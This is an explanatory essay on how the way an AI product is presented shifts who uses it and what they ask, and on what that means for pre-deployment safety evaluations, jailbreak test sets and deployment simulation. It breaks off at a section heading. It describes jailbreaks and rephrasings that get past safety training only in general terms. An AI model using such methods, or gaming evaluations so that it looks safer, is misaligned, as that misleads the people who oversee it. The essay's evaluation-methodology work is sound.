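# How the way an AI product is presented changes the requests it receives, and what that does to safety evaluations

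## What a safety evaluation assumes about the requests a model will receive

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs on an AI model before its release. The testers send the model a set of prompts and grade each response against a written policy, often using a second model as the grader. The share of responses that break the policy is the failure rate. Large AI companies publish these rates at launch in documents called system cards. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), regulators have begun to treat such results as their main evidence when they oversee a model.

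Forecasting harm from a failure rate requires an assumption about what people will ask the model. What they ask may depend on how the company presents the product, including its name, its advertising, and the modes in its menu. Testers usually choose their prompts before the product has any users, so their choice includes a guess about those users, even if they didn't intend one.

### Where test prompts come from

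*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the industry's usual test suites as drawing on handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts (generated by a model or a program), and prompts that testers picked from real traffic because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. Most large suites combine several of these.

The safety evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 combines handwritten and synthetic material. One part uses single prompts, some clearly harmful and some clearly benign, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, objective and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. The test on influence operations has 16 such scenarios,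 each producing ten conversations.

Adversarial prompts come from people or programs that try to make the model break its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusal training. Attacker models developed these prompts by trying them on earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, to check that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's patterns.

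OpenAI's main content tests, the Production Benchmarks, instead use real conversations, built around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This is partly because the older "Standard" set had become too easy. In the system card for GPT-5, an earlier model, OpenAI explained that its recent models handled that set almost perfectly, so it no longer showed small changes in safety. Harder prompts can reveal those changes, but replacing easy prompts with them tends to make the test less representative of the conversations most people have.

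All of these can become a fixed prompt set, a list that testers choose in advance and reuse whatever product the model goes into. Fixed sets also dominate the public literature. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They found that 81% test only risks that their makers defined beforehand, typically with predetermined triggers, and that 79% mainly or only report a pass/fail rate.

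### The failure rate as an average over prompts

The assumption about users becomes visible once the failure rate is written out:

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

Here $x$ is any input the model might receive, whether a single question or a long conversation up to the user's latest message. The term $p(x)$ is the share of all inputs that are $x$, and $f(x)$ is the chance that the model breaks a rule when it responds to $x$. For a released product, $p$ is the request distribution, which is how often the product receives each kind of request.

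$f(x)$ is a probability because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) therefore estimates failure by sending the same prompt many times, at varying levels of randomness. Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers drew five responses to each of 328 adversarial prompts and flagged four of the prompts (1.2%). For one of the four, only about half of the sampled responses were bad, so $f$ for that prompt was near 0.5. The share of bad responses among all 1,640 would be closer to the failure rate a user would encounter, but it can't be calculated from the published counts.

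$f$ also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's first message. On harmful single-turn tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Failures fell roughly elevenfold, from about 5.3% to 0.5%, and because the test requests were the same in both cases, all of that change is in $f$.

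A fixed prompt set measures $f$ under its own $p$. HarmBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 400 prompts. A tester who runs each one once and averages the results gives each prompt a weight of 1/400 and every other possible request a weight of zero. Nobody believes real traffic looks like this, and for many purposes the difference doesn't matter.

The mix of requests a model receives greatly affects its measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests for harassing messages and on one in 10,000 of all other requests. A test set containing only harassment requests gives a failure rate of 20%, or 20,000 per 100,000 turns. In a product where one request in 1,000 asks for harassment, the same model fails at a rate of 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 30 per 100,000. Both figures describe the model correctly, but for different mixes of requests.

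OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two very different rates for harassment. On the challenging harassment prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, so about 18% of its responses broke the policy. OpenAI also replayed recent real conversations to the model and graded its next response, a method called deployment simulation. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, a rate some 300 times lower. The first figure is a share of hard harassment cases and the second is a share of all conversation turns, so the gap reflects both the rarity of the topic and the difficulty of the chosen examples. OpenAI calls the replay pipeline experimental and is still working to reduce its biases, but even if the estimate were off by several-fold, the two rates would remain very far apart.

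### Comparing models and predicting harm

People put evaluation scores to two uses, and only one of them needs a realistic $p$.

Testers often want to find weaknesses, or to learn whether a new model is safer than the last one. To find a weakness, they don't need to know how often users will send a given prompt, because one reproducible set of instructions for a weapon proves that the model can produce them. Some scores are not averages. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker gets a budget of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in every one. This is a sensible way to measure resistance to a determined attacker, but it doesn't measure how many such attackers there will be.

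Comparing models requires only slightly stronger assumptions about $p$. If model A fails less often than model B on every prompt, then A has the lower $R$ under any $p$ that gives some weight to those prompts, and an artificial test set ranks the two correctly. If A is better on fraud and worse on hate speech, the ranking depends on how common each type of request is. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested how robust such rankings are by running the prompt sets from five benchmarks with every benchmark's scoring method, 25 combinations in all. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but the ranks of fine-tuned models (those trained further on new data) varied considerably. The benchmarks agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud or adult content than on privacy, political campaigning, or hate, harassment and violence.

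Small samples also make models hard to compare. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, another standard list of harmful requests, has 520, which gives a 22.6% chance. So finding no difference on a public benchmark between two models with low failure rates is weak evidence that they are equally safe, even if the benchmark's prompts match what real users ask.

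Prediction is the more demanding use because the evaluator wants $R$ under the $p$ of the actual product, and a score under some other $p$ doesn't supply it without a further assumption. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a model fails on one region of possible prompts and nowhere else. A test that almost never samples that region will probably find no failures, but the product will fail almost all the time if its real traffic consists almost entirely of prompts from that region. Zero failures in 520 independent draws gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but only for requests drawn the way the test drew them. The result sets no upper bound for the deployed product until someone argues for a link between the two distributions.

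For ordinary traffic, the failure rate measured on a real test set is probably higher than the true rate most of the time, because developers fill these sets with hard cases and often switch off other safeguards, such as the classifiers that block some outputs. The GPT-5.5 harassment figures fit this pattern. But the measured rate is a guaranteed upper limit only if real users never find a kind of request on which the model does worse than on the test. This is open to doubt because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, simple rephrasings of a harmful prompt, such as putting it in the past tense, can get past safety training. The same report describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and real-world behaviour, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000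 real interactions. An upper limit that may be 300 times too high is also of little help to someone deciding how many human reviewers to hire, or whether a redesign has made things worse.

Yu and colleagues propose a partial repair. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse in some category by the prevalence of that category in real conversations:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

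For Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, the calculation uses refusal rates of 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate and toxicity. The prevalences, 0.05% and 0.14%, come from WildChat, a public set of chats. Multiplying each prevalence by the share of requests the model doesn't refuse gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hate and toxicity requests per 100,000 queries. On refusal rates alone, the model looks roughly twice as weak on hate as on self-harm, but weighting by prevalence makes the difference about sixfold.

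This is the formula for $R$ with prompts grouped into categories. The grouping implicitly assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts are a fair sample of what people ask about self-harm. The prevalences also come from one collection of chats, and a product with a different audience could have quite different ones.

### What system cards claim about their test prompts

Developers are fairly open about these limits in recent system cards. OpenAI writes that error rates on the Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra "are not representative of average production traffic." It also warns readers not to take the results of its tests for users under 18 "as estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur" in typical use. It says the low scores of two earlier models on the fixed jailbreak set are "not representative of performance on real production traffic" because attackers had designed the prompts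 to beat earlier models.

OpenAI has become more careful in how it describes its Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5 card, when the benchmarks were still new, it described them as conversations "representative of production data". In the 2026 cards, it makes the much narrower claim that they are "representative of challenging examples from production data". In the GPT-5.6 card, it also puts challenging prompts and forecasts from deployment simulation in separate sections, which matches the distinction between comparing models and predicting their behavior in deployment.

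OpenAI cautions that its GPT-5.5 forecasts from representative traffic "reflect a particular point in time", because the traffic changes. The forecasts are based on what people asked the previous model in the products that existed then.

### How far public benchmarks are from ordinary use

Mostly, only developers can inspect the traffic their products receive. Kaur tried to measure the mismatch between test prompts and real requests by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

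The comparison uses two methods to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists. TF-IDF counts words and gives more weight to unusual ones. MiniLM, a small neural network, gives similar lists to sentences with related meanings even when their wording differs. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries with TF-IDF, and 0.19 and 0.055 with MiniLM. By both methods, benchmark prompts were on average more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

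Kaur also measured distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and the benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. These distances have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other. The two benchmarks are about as far from each other as they are from ordinary chats. Adding a second benchmark to the first doesn't make an evaluator's test set more like a sample of real requests.

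The evidence is observational and fairly modest. Texts on a single theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix of topics, so the similarity result is close to what one would expect from lists of harmful requests. Distance between texts is also a poor guide to error in $R$, since a model might fail equally often on two prompts that look nothing alike. Kaur's most important caveat is that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, so the comparison "does not bound the distance to the adversarial component" of real traffic. A benchmark of attacks could be far from everyday questions and still be very close to what real attackers send, which is what its designers wanted. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

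### Deployment framing

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations ignore context, although a model's safety in use depends on who is using it and for what purpose. A company controls part of that context through deployment framing, which is how it presents a product to users: the name, the description, the mode labels, the advertising, and any persona (a character with a name, voice or personality that the system speaks as). The term excludes the model itself and the rules it follows.

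Deployment framing includes mode labels, such as "spicy", which the chatbot Grok has used, and product descriptions. OpenAI describes its product "dots", which runs on GPT-6 Astra, as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Anthropic releases one set of model weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted.

Companies seldom change the framing alone. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in some fields as well as a different name, and an agent that acts on a user's behalf can do damage in more ways than a chat window can. Comparing failure rates between two such products would mix changes in $p$ with changes in $f$. For its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it uses in production and treated the names Fable and Mythos as interchangeable, except where it compared results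 with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Since the weights are identical, that is a reasonable way to report $f$. But the general public and a group of vetted biologists probably send different requests.

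## How presentation can change a failure rate when the model stays the same

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a new name and new advertising but keeps the same model, rules and system prompt. In the formula for the failure rate, $R = \sum_x p(x) f(x)$, every $f(x)$ stays the same. $R$ can still change, because the new presentation may change $p(x)$ by bringing in different people or leading the same people to ask for different things.

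### Who asks, and what they ask for

To separate those two possibilities, divide the users into groups and write the request distribution under framing $F$ as a mixture:

$$p_F(x) = \sum_g w_g(F)\, q_g(x \mid F)$$

Here $w_g(F)$ is the share of all requests that come from group $g$ when the product has framing $F$, and $q_g(x \mid F)$ is the share of that group's requests that are $x$. Evaluators can choose whatever groups they find useful, such as age bands, or new and long-standing users.

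A product's presentation can change who uses it (user selection), which changes the weights $w$. It can also lead the same person to ask differently (behaviour change), which changes $q$. An advertisement for an "unfiltered" assistant might attract people who had no interest in the old product, and might also make a long-standing customer curious about what the assistant will now agree to.

The separation between selection and behaviour change is imperfect, because $w$ counts requests rather than people. If the existing members of one group start sending twice as many messages, that group's weight rises even though nobody new has joined. Without account histories, an evaluator will mistake some behaviour change for selection.

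The way a product is presented can increase adversarial probing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system break its rules, whether to cause harm, out of curiosity or for fun. It may attract new users who want to test the limits, or lead existing users to start testing them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a product fails on one in 100,000 ordinary requests and two in 100 probing requests. If 0.5% of requests are probes, the overall rate is 0.005 × 0.02 + 0.995 × 0.00001, or about 11 failures per 100,000 requests. About ten of those come from probes, so a small change in the share of probes has a large effect on the overall rate.

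The company then changes the framing, and probing rises to 3% of requests. The overall failure rate rises to about 61 per 100,000. The people who probe might also become more persistent, rewording refused requests or building up to them over a longer conversation. If this doubled their success rate to 4% per request, the overall failure rate would be about 121 per 100,000.

| Situation | Share of requests that are probes | Share of probes that succeed | Failures per 100,000 requests | Result on a fixed set of the original probes |
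|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old framing | 0.5% | 2% | 11 | 2% |
| More persistent probing only | 0.5% | 4% | 21 | 2% |
| More probing only | 3% | 2% | 61 | 2% |
| More probing, and more persistent | 3% | 4% | 121 | 2% |

The product's failure rate has gone up elevenfold, but an evaluator who reruns the original probes still gets 2% every time. That result is correct, because the model resists those prompts as well as it did before.

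The share of the rise attributed to selection depends on the order in which the evaluator adds the two changes. Suppose newcomers send all of the extra probes, and the extra persistence is a change in how people behave. If the evaluator adds the newcomers first, the rate rises from 11 to 61 failures per 100,000, and persistence then raises it to 121, so selection accounts for 50 and behaviour change for 60. If the evaluator adds persistence first, the rate rises from 11 to 21, and the newcomers then raise it to 121, so selection accounts for 100 and behaviour change for 10.

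Economists have the same problem when they split a change in, say, income inequality between two causes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives a formula with a third term for the joint effect, which older methods assign entirely to one cause or the other. In the chatbot example, selection alone adds 50, behaviour change alone adds 10, and the remaining 50 arises only because there are more probers and each also succeeds more often. Reporting all three numbers is probably the most honest choice.

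The split also depends on the assumption about newcomers. If long-standing users sent the extra probes, the whole rise of 110 would count as behaviour change, with the same failure rates at every stage.

The failure rate also leaves out volume, so it isn't enough to decide how many people a review team needs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of incidents as the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, so incidents can rise while the probability falls. With 10 million requests a day under the old framing, the product above has about 1,100 failures a day. If a family-friendly campaign doubles the ordinary requests and leaves the number of probes unchanged, the rate falls from 11 to 6 per 100,000, but failures rise to about 1,200 a day.

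### An experiment that separated the system from the prompts

There is good randomised evidence that people change their prompts in response to the system they are using. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,893 people who each had at least ten tries at reproducing a target picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that silently rewrote prompts, so selection can't explain the differences between the groups. Nobody knew which system they had, so the study doesn't show whether people also respond to a system's label.

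People using the plain DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2, and their pictures came closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The model change alone accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%. Most of the rest, 0.0079, came from DALL-E 3 users' better prompts.

Here too, prompting's share of the improvement depends on whether the prompts or the model change first. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, the gain was only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So if the prompts change first, prompting accounts for about 12% of the improvement instead of 48%. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail.

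This experiment applies to safety only by analogy. Participants were trying to copy pictures and could earn a cash bonus for doing it well. They used different models, with no labels to react to. A test of deployment framing would instead give everyone the same model under different names. Still, the replay technique could be used directly in such a test, and the result makes it hard to believe that people's requests depend only on who they are.

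### Covariate shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term "covariate shift" when the inputs change but the response to each input doesn't. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and defines it as a difference in the distribution of inputs between training and test, while the distribution of outputs given an input stays the same.

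A pure relabelling meets both conditions. It changes $p$ but not $f$, provided $x$ includes the whole conversation so far. This holds even in the last row of the table, where probes succeed twice as often because people have switched to prompts on which the model was already weak, not because it has become weaker against any particular prompt.

But evaluators usually work with categories of prompts, such as "self-harm" or "jailbreak attempt", rather than individual prompts, and at that level the second condition can fail. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for splitting a drop in performance into a part from changed inputs and a part from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. In its running example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data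 came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds the model often misclassifies, or people with the same characteristics might have different chances of employment there.

Their method also allows a coarser description, $Z$, in place of the full input. If $Z$ records only whether a prompt is a probe, the rise from 2% to 4% looks like a change in how the model responds to probes. The full text of each prompt shows that the prompts changed instead. Both descriptions are legitimate, but an engineer who has only the coarser one may look for a newly introduced fault in the model, even though the model hasn't changed.

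A second difficulty is that the new requests may be unlike anything in the old data. Cai and colleagues can compare the two relationships only over inputs that are reasonably common in both the old and new data, and they put poor performance on rare or unseen inputs in a separate term. The standard correction for covariate shift, which reweights old examples to match the new mix, has the same limit. If a companion persona leads people to start romantic role-play that nobody attempted with the plain assistant, the old data contains no such conversations to reweight.

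Whether an answer counts as a failure can also depend on the user. A frank answer about alcohol may be fine for an adult but break the policy for a 14-year-old. If a new framing brings in younger users, the proportion of answers that break the policy may rise even if the text of the requests and replies stays the same. The covariate-shift description still applies if $x$ includes the user's age, but then the evaluator has to know that age.

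In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared prompts from WildChat, the public chat collection, across time, place and type of user. They grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many queries they sent a day. On a similarity score where numbers near zero mean very different prompts, earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged 0.05.

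They then fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one slice and tested them on another. Models trained on data that matched the test slice beat the mismatched ones in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the slices were different user groups. Another language model judged the answers on quality, not safety. The data are observational, and WildChat's queries went to various OpenAI models, so some of the drift over time may come from people adapting to a newer model, as in the image experiment. The study supports the claim that a change in $w$ can produce a large change in $p$, but it doesn't show whether the change is large for the small, dangerous part of the traffic.

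### Performative prediction

Covariate shift refers to a change in the inputs, whatever its cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies one cause, the deployment of the system itself. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss (a measure of error) on a data point $z$, the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

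$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining on the incoming data would then produce the same model, which is not necessarily the best one available. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares such stable points to echo chambers, because the data a developer sees there never provide evidence against the model.

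Suppose a chatbot refuses most medical questions, and people with medical questions stop using it. The remaining requests are mainly about homework, where refusing medical questions does no harm. The developer can keep retraining on recent conversations without finding a reason to change the refusals, even though a different policy might have served a different set of users better.

The central idea fits deployment framing well, since a company that releases a product influences the requests it will get. The idea is also broader than covariate shift because, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, $\mathcal{D}$ can capture changes in both the inputs and the outcomes that follow from them.

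Taken literally, however, the framework rules out any effect of presentation when the model stays the same, because $\mathcal{D}$ depends only on $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must induce the same distribution. Renaming a chatbot doesn't change $\theta$, so in their framework it can't change $\mathcal{D}$ either. The obvious fix is to write $\mathcal{D}(\theta, F)$, where $F$ is the framing, which the company also chooses.

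Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a developer can lower performative risk by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by steering, which means shifting the data toward easier cases. When only the framing changes, the whole effect is steering. A company could cut a product's failure rate substantially by making it look dull to people who enjoy trying to break AI systems. The product would fail less often, but that would not be evidence that the model had become safer, and the people probing it may have moved to other products.

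*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models users who divide their time among services according to how well each one serves them, while each service keeps retraining on the users it has. In every stable outcome, each sub-population uses a single service. If chatbots behaved like this, probers would collect at the most permissive one, and an industry-wide average of probing would be a poor guide to any single product. However, this is a mathematical result about idealised services, and real developers don't usually retrain their models to better serve people who attack them.

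The main theorem in performative prediction doesn't apply here either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in $\theta$ causes only a small change in the data. A large neural network's loss function doesn't meet the first requirement. For the second, it isn't clear what would count as a small change in a label, because nobody has a measure of distance between "standard" and "spicy", and a single word on a menu could plausibly change the traffic more than months of training.

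Requests also change for reasons unrelated to the company. Williams and colleagues mention world events, seasonal patterns and new third-party tools. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the framework to data that both respond to the deployed model and drift on their own. This is closer to the situation of an evaluator who sees probing rise in the month after a relaunch and has to decide how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

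### Why a relaunch doesn't reveal the effect of the label

A new label usually arrives on the same day as new rules, a new system prompt, a new price or a new interface, so comparing before and after shows only their combined effect. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data are consistent with several different causes, and collecting more of the same data won't separate them.

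These other changes affect different parts of the formula. New rules change what counts as a failure. A new system prompt changes $f$, and may also change $p$ once users notice that the model behaves differently. A new price or interface mostly changes $p$, as the label does, so its effect is the hardest to separate from the label's.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards and users as well as their names, so a difference in their failure rates could come from any of the three. The same problem arises with versions for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version with stronger protections and more parental controls. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A lower failure rate in that version could come from the protections, the label, or the users being teenagers.

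Having the private logs isn't enough to tell how much of a change in failure rate comes from users. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that misbehaviour rates there often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. They caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment confound the analysis, so they couldn't isolate the effect of users.

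### Comparisons that could isolate the label

The most direct way to test whether a new label changes users' behaviour is to show it to a random half of existing users and keep the model, system prompt, rules, price and layout identical. These users joined before the experiment began, so the label can't have attracted them. It might still drive some of them away, which is a kind of selection, so the analysis should count failures per person assigned as well as per request. If the label belongs to an optional mode, the analysis should compare people who were offered the mode with people who weren't, because those who choose a "spicy" setting would probably have sent different requests anyway.

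Measuring selection requires a change that people see before they join. Karlan and Zinman (2009) used such a change in *Observing Unobservables*, a study of 58,000 letters that a South African lender sent to former clients. They randomised the interest rate in the letter and, separately, the rate in the final contract, which borrowers learned only after accepting the letter's rate. Differences in repayment between borrowers who had the same contract rate but different letter rates reflect who responded to each offer. If the letter rate was the same and the contract rate differed, differences in repayment reflect how the terms affected borrowers' behaviour.

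An AI company could randomise the advertisement and the label inside the product in the same way:

| | Plain label in the product | "Unfiltered" label in the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain advertisement** | Baseline | Behaviour change |
| **"Unfiltered" advertisement** | Mostly selection | Both, plus any joint effect |

The lower left cell is "mostly" selection because an advertisement can keep influencing people after they arrive. Someone who came for an unfiltered assistant may press a plain one harder, expecting it to comply. The borrowers' case has a similar complication, since the rate in the letter could attract people who already expected to put less effort into repaying.

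Results from other markets give little basis for guessing which route will be larger. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the contract terms changed borrowers' behaviour, and weaker evidence of selection. By contrast, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, a field experiment on a water purifier in Zambia, found that higher prices selected households that would use the product more, but that paying more had no consistent psychological effect on use. Both studies are randomised, but loans and water purifiers are only analogies for chatbots.

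If a company has already launched everything together, it can still measure some of the effects separately by replaying requests. It can measure the effect of the changed requests by sending the old and new ones to one model, with the same system prompt and rules, and the effect of the changed configuration by sending one set of requests through both configurations. Replay doesn't show how much the label, price and interface each contributed to the change in requests. A company could isolate the label's effect by introducing it in some countries a few months before others, with everything else the same, and using the later countries to estimate how requests would have changed without the label.

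Measuring probing would also take far fewer requests than measuring failures. With the numbers from the worked example, an experiment needs about 23,000 requests in each arm for an 80% chance of distinguishing 11 failures per 100,000 from 61. Distinguishing 0.5% probing from 3% takes about 430 in each arm. Both figures assume that requests are independent. Real experiments will need more, because one determined person can send hundreds of requests. The program that flags probes also has to be accurate. If it catches every probe but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, the measured shares will be about 1.5% and 4%, and a sixfold rise will look less than threefold.

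Recruiting paid participants doesn't require a company's cooperation, but it changes how hard people try. Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012) show in *Selective trials* that when outcomes depend on effort the experimenter can't observe, an ordinary randomised trial is still internally consistent but may not generalise well. Probing a model depends heavily on effort. A participant with twenty minutes and a flat fee might try two or three rewordings of a request, while a bored teenager would try fifty.

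Even a perfect experiment inside one product would miss the effect of publicity. News coverage of a provocative mode, and jailbreaks that its users post online, would also reach people who saw the plain label. Those people might start probing too, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups even as the number of failures rose in both.

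## What usage logs show about who uses which product for what

Most of the evidence on how requests differ between products comes from usage logs, which record conversations people had for their own reasons. Researchers didn't assign these people to products, so the comparisons are observational and can't isolate the effect of how a product is presented. The logs can still show whether the request distribution $p$ varies enough between products to matter to an evaluator.

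### Shared conversations from five chatbots

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, and Perplexity, which specialises in answering questions from web searches. Each product lets users create a public link to a conversation. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025.

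A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted every user message into one of 24 topics, which the researchers merged into seven groups. Its labels matched human labels on 82% of a sample of 100 English messages. Information seeking made up 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, 42.8% on Grok, 38.3% on Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of technical help, at 17.0%, but Llama put 25.5% of Claude's messages under "other" or "unknown". Labelling errors might explain the four-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT, but Perplexity's lead is probably too large for that.

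Yan and colleagues conclude that people match their requests to what they see as each product's strengths. This is plausible, but a product's reputation usually depends partly on its features. Perplexity lists its sources, and Grok can look up recent posts on the social network X. People may take factual questions to Perplexity because the company presents it as an answer engine, or because it answers factual questions well.

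The shares of user turns flagged by two automatic classifiers are more relevant to safety. OpenAI's moderation tool flags content such as hate, sexual material and violence. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flags rude, obscene, insulting or threatening language. The researchers could use Detoxify only on the languages it supports, which made up about 73% of the data.

| Product | Conversations | User turns flagged by OpenAI's tool | User turns flagged by Detoxify | Conversations with a user turn flagged by OpenAI's tool |
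|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 14,415 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 3.8% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude | 946 | 2.7% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Grok's rate per turn is three times Perplexity's when measured with OpenAI's tool. With Detoxify, Claude moves from fourth place to first, and the other four stay in the same order. Counting conversations instead of turns puts Gemini first and Grok third. Only Perplexity has the same rank under every method, and it is always last.

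Flagged turns make up a larger share of user turns on Grok than on ChatGPT, but Grok's conversations are shorter, averaging 3.69 turns against 5.28. Multiplying each average by the product's flag rate gives about 15 flagged user turns per 100 conversations for both. Reporting failures per 100,000 turns would therefore show a difference between the two products that counting them per conversation would not.

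Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations, and the 6.1% corresponds to about 58 of them. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 4.6% to 7.6%, a range that includes the rates for both Grok and ChatGPT. This estimate assumes the conversations are a random sample of Claude's traffic, which they aren't.

Users choose which conversations to share, and they may choose differently on each product. Some keep embarrassing conversations private, while others post conversations because they are outrageous. xAI built Grok into X, a platform designed for posting. If Grok's users were about three times as willing as Perplexity's to share a flagged conversation rather than an ordinary one, that alone could produce the gap between the two products, even if both received identical requests. The conversations also cover different periods. Grok's all date from December 2024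 or later, ChatGPT's go back to May 2023, and Claude's have no dates.

Flags are also an unreliable measure of harmful requests. A violent scene pasted in by a novelist may trigger one, while a politely worded request for a phishing email may not.

Finally, what users type later in a conversation depends on how the model answered their earlier messages. A user may give up if the model refuses their first sexual request, but send ten more if it complies. In all five products, conversations with more toxic user turns also had more toxic responses, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's responses and 2.9% of ChatGPT's. Part of Grok's higher rate of flagged user turns may therefore come from $f$, the model's tendency to comply, rather than from the people Grok attracts. Comparing only the first message of each conversation would remove this influence.

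### Donated histories and a reversed ranking

Researchers can avoid getting only the conversations people choose to share by asking for their complete histories. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek (a Chinese chatbot) through a website for paid study participants. The participants used European privacy law to get copies of their data from the companies, then donated them. People with something to hide may still have declined to take part.

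The study, which is about when chatbots search the web, shows how comparing products by their usage logs can mislead. In the donated logs, Claude searched in 2.6% of turns, the lowest rate of the four products, and ChatGPT searched in 6.1%, the highest. Amani and colleagues thought these rates were hard to compare because the products' users had sent different prompts, so they sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. Claude searched the web on 825 of them and the GPT model on 140, reversing their order in the logs.

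Different prompts may not explain the whole reversal, because the logs include older models, the test used the companies' programming interfaces instead of their apps, and half of the test prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched. But anyone who saw only the logs would have concluded that Claude was the model least inclined to search. Logs could similarly make a permissive model look safe if its users seldom ask for anything forbidden.

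### Roleplay on OpenRouter

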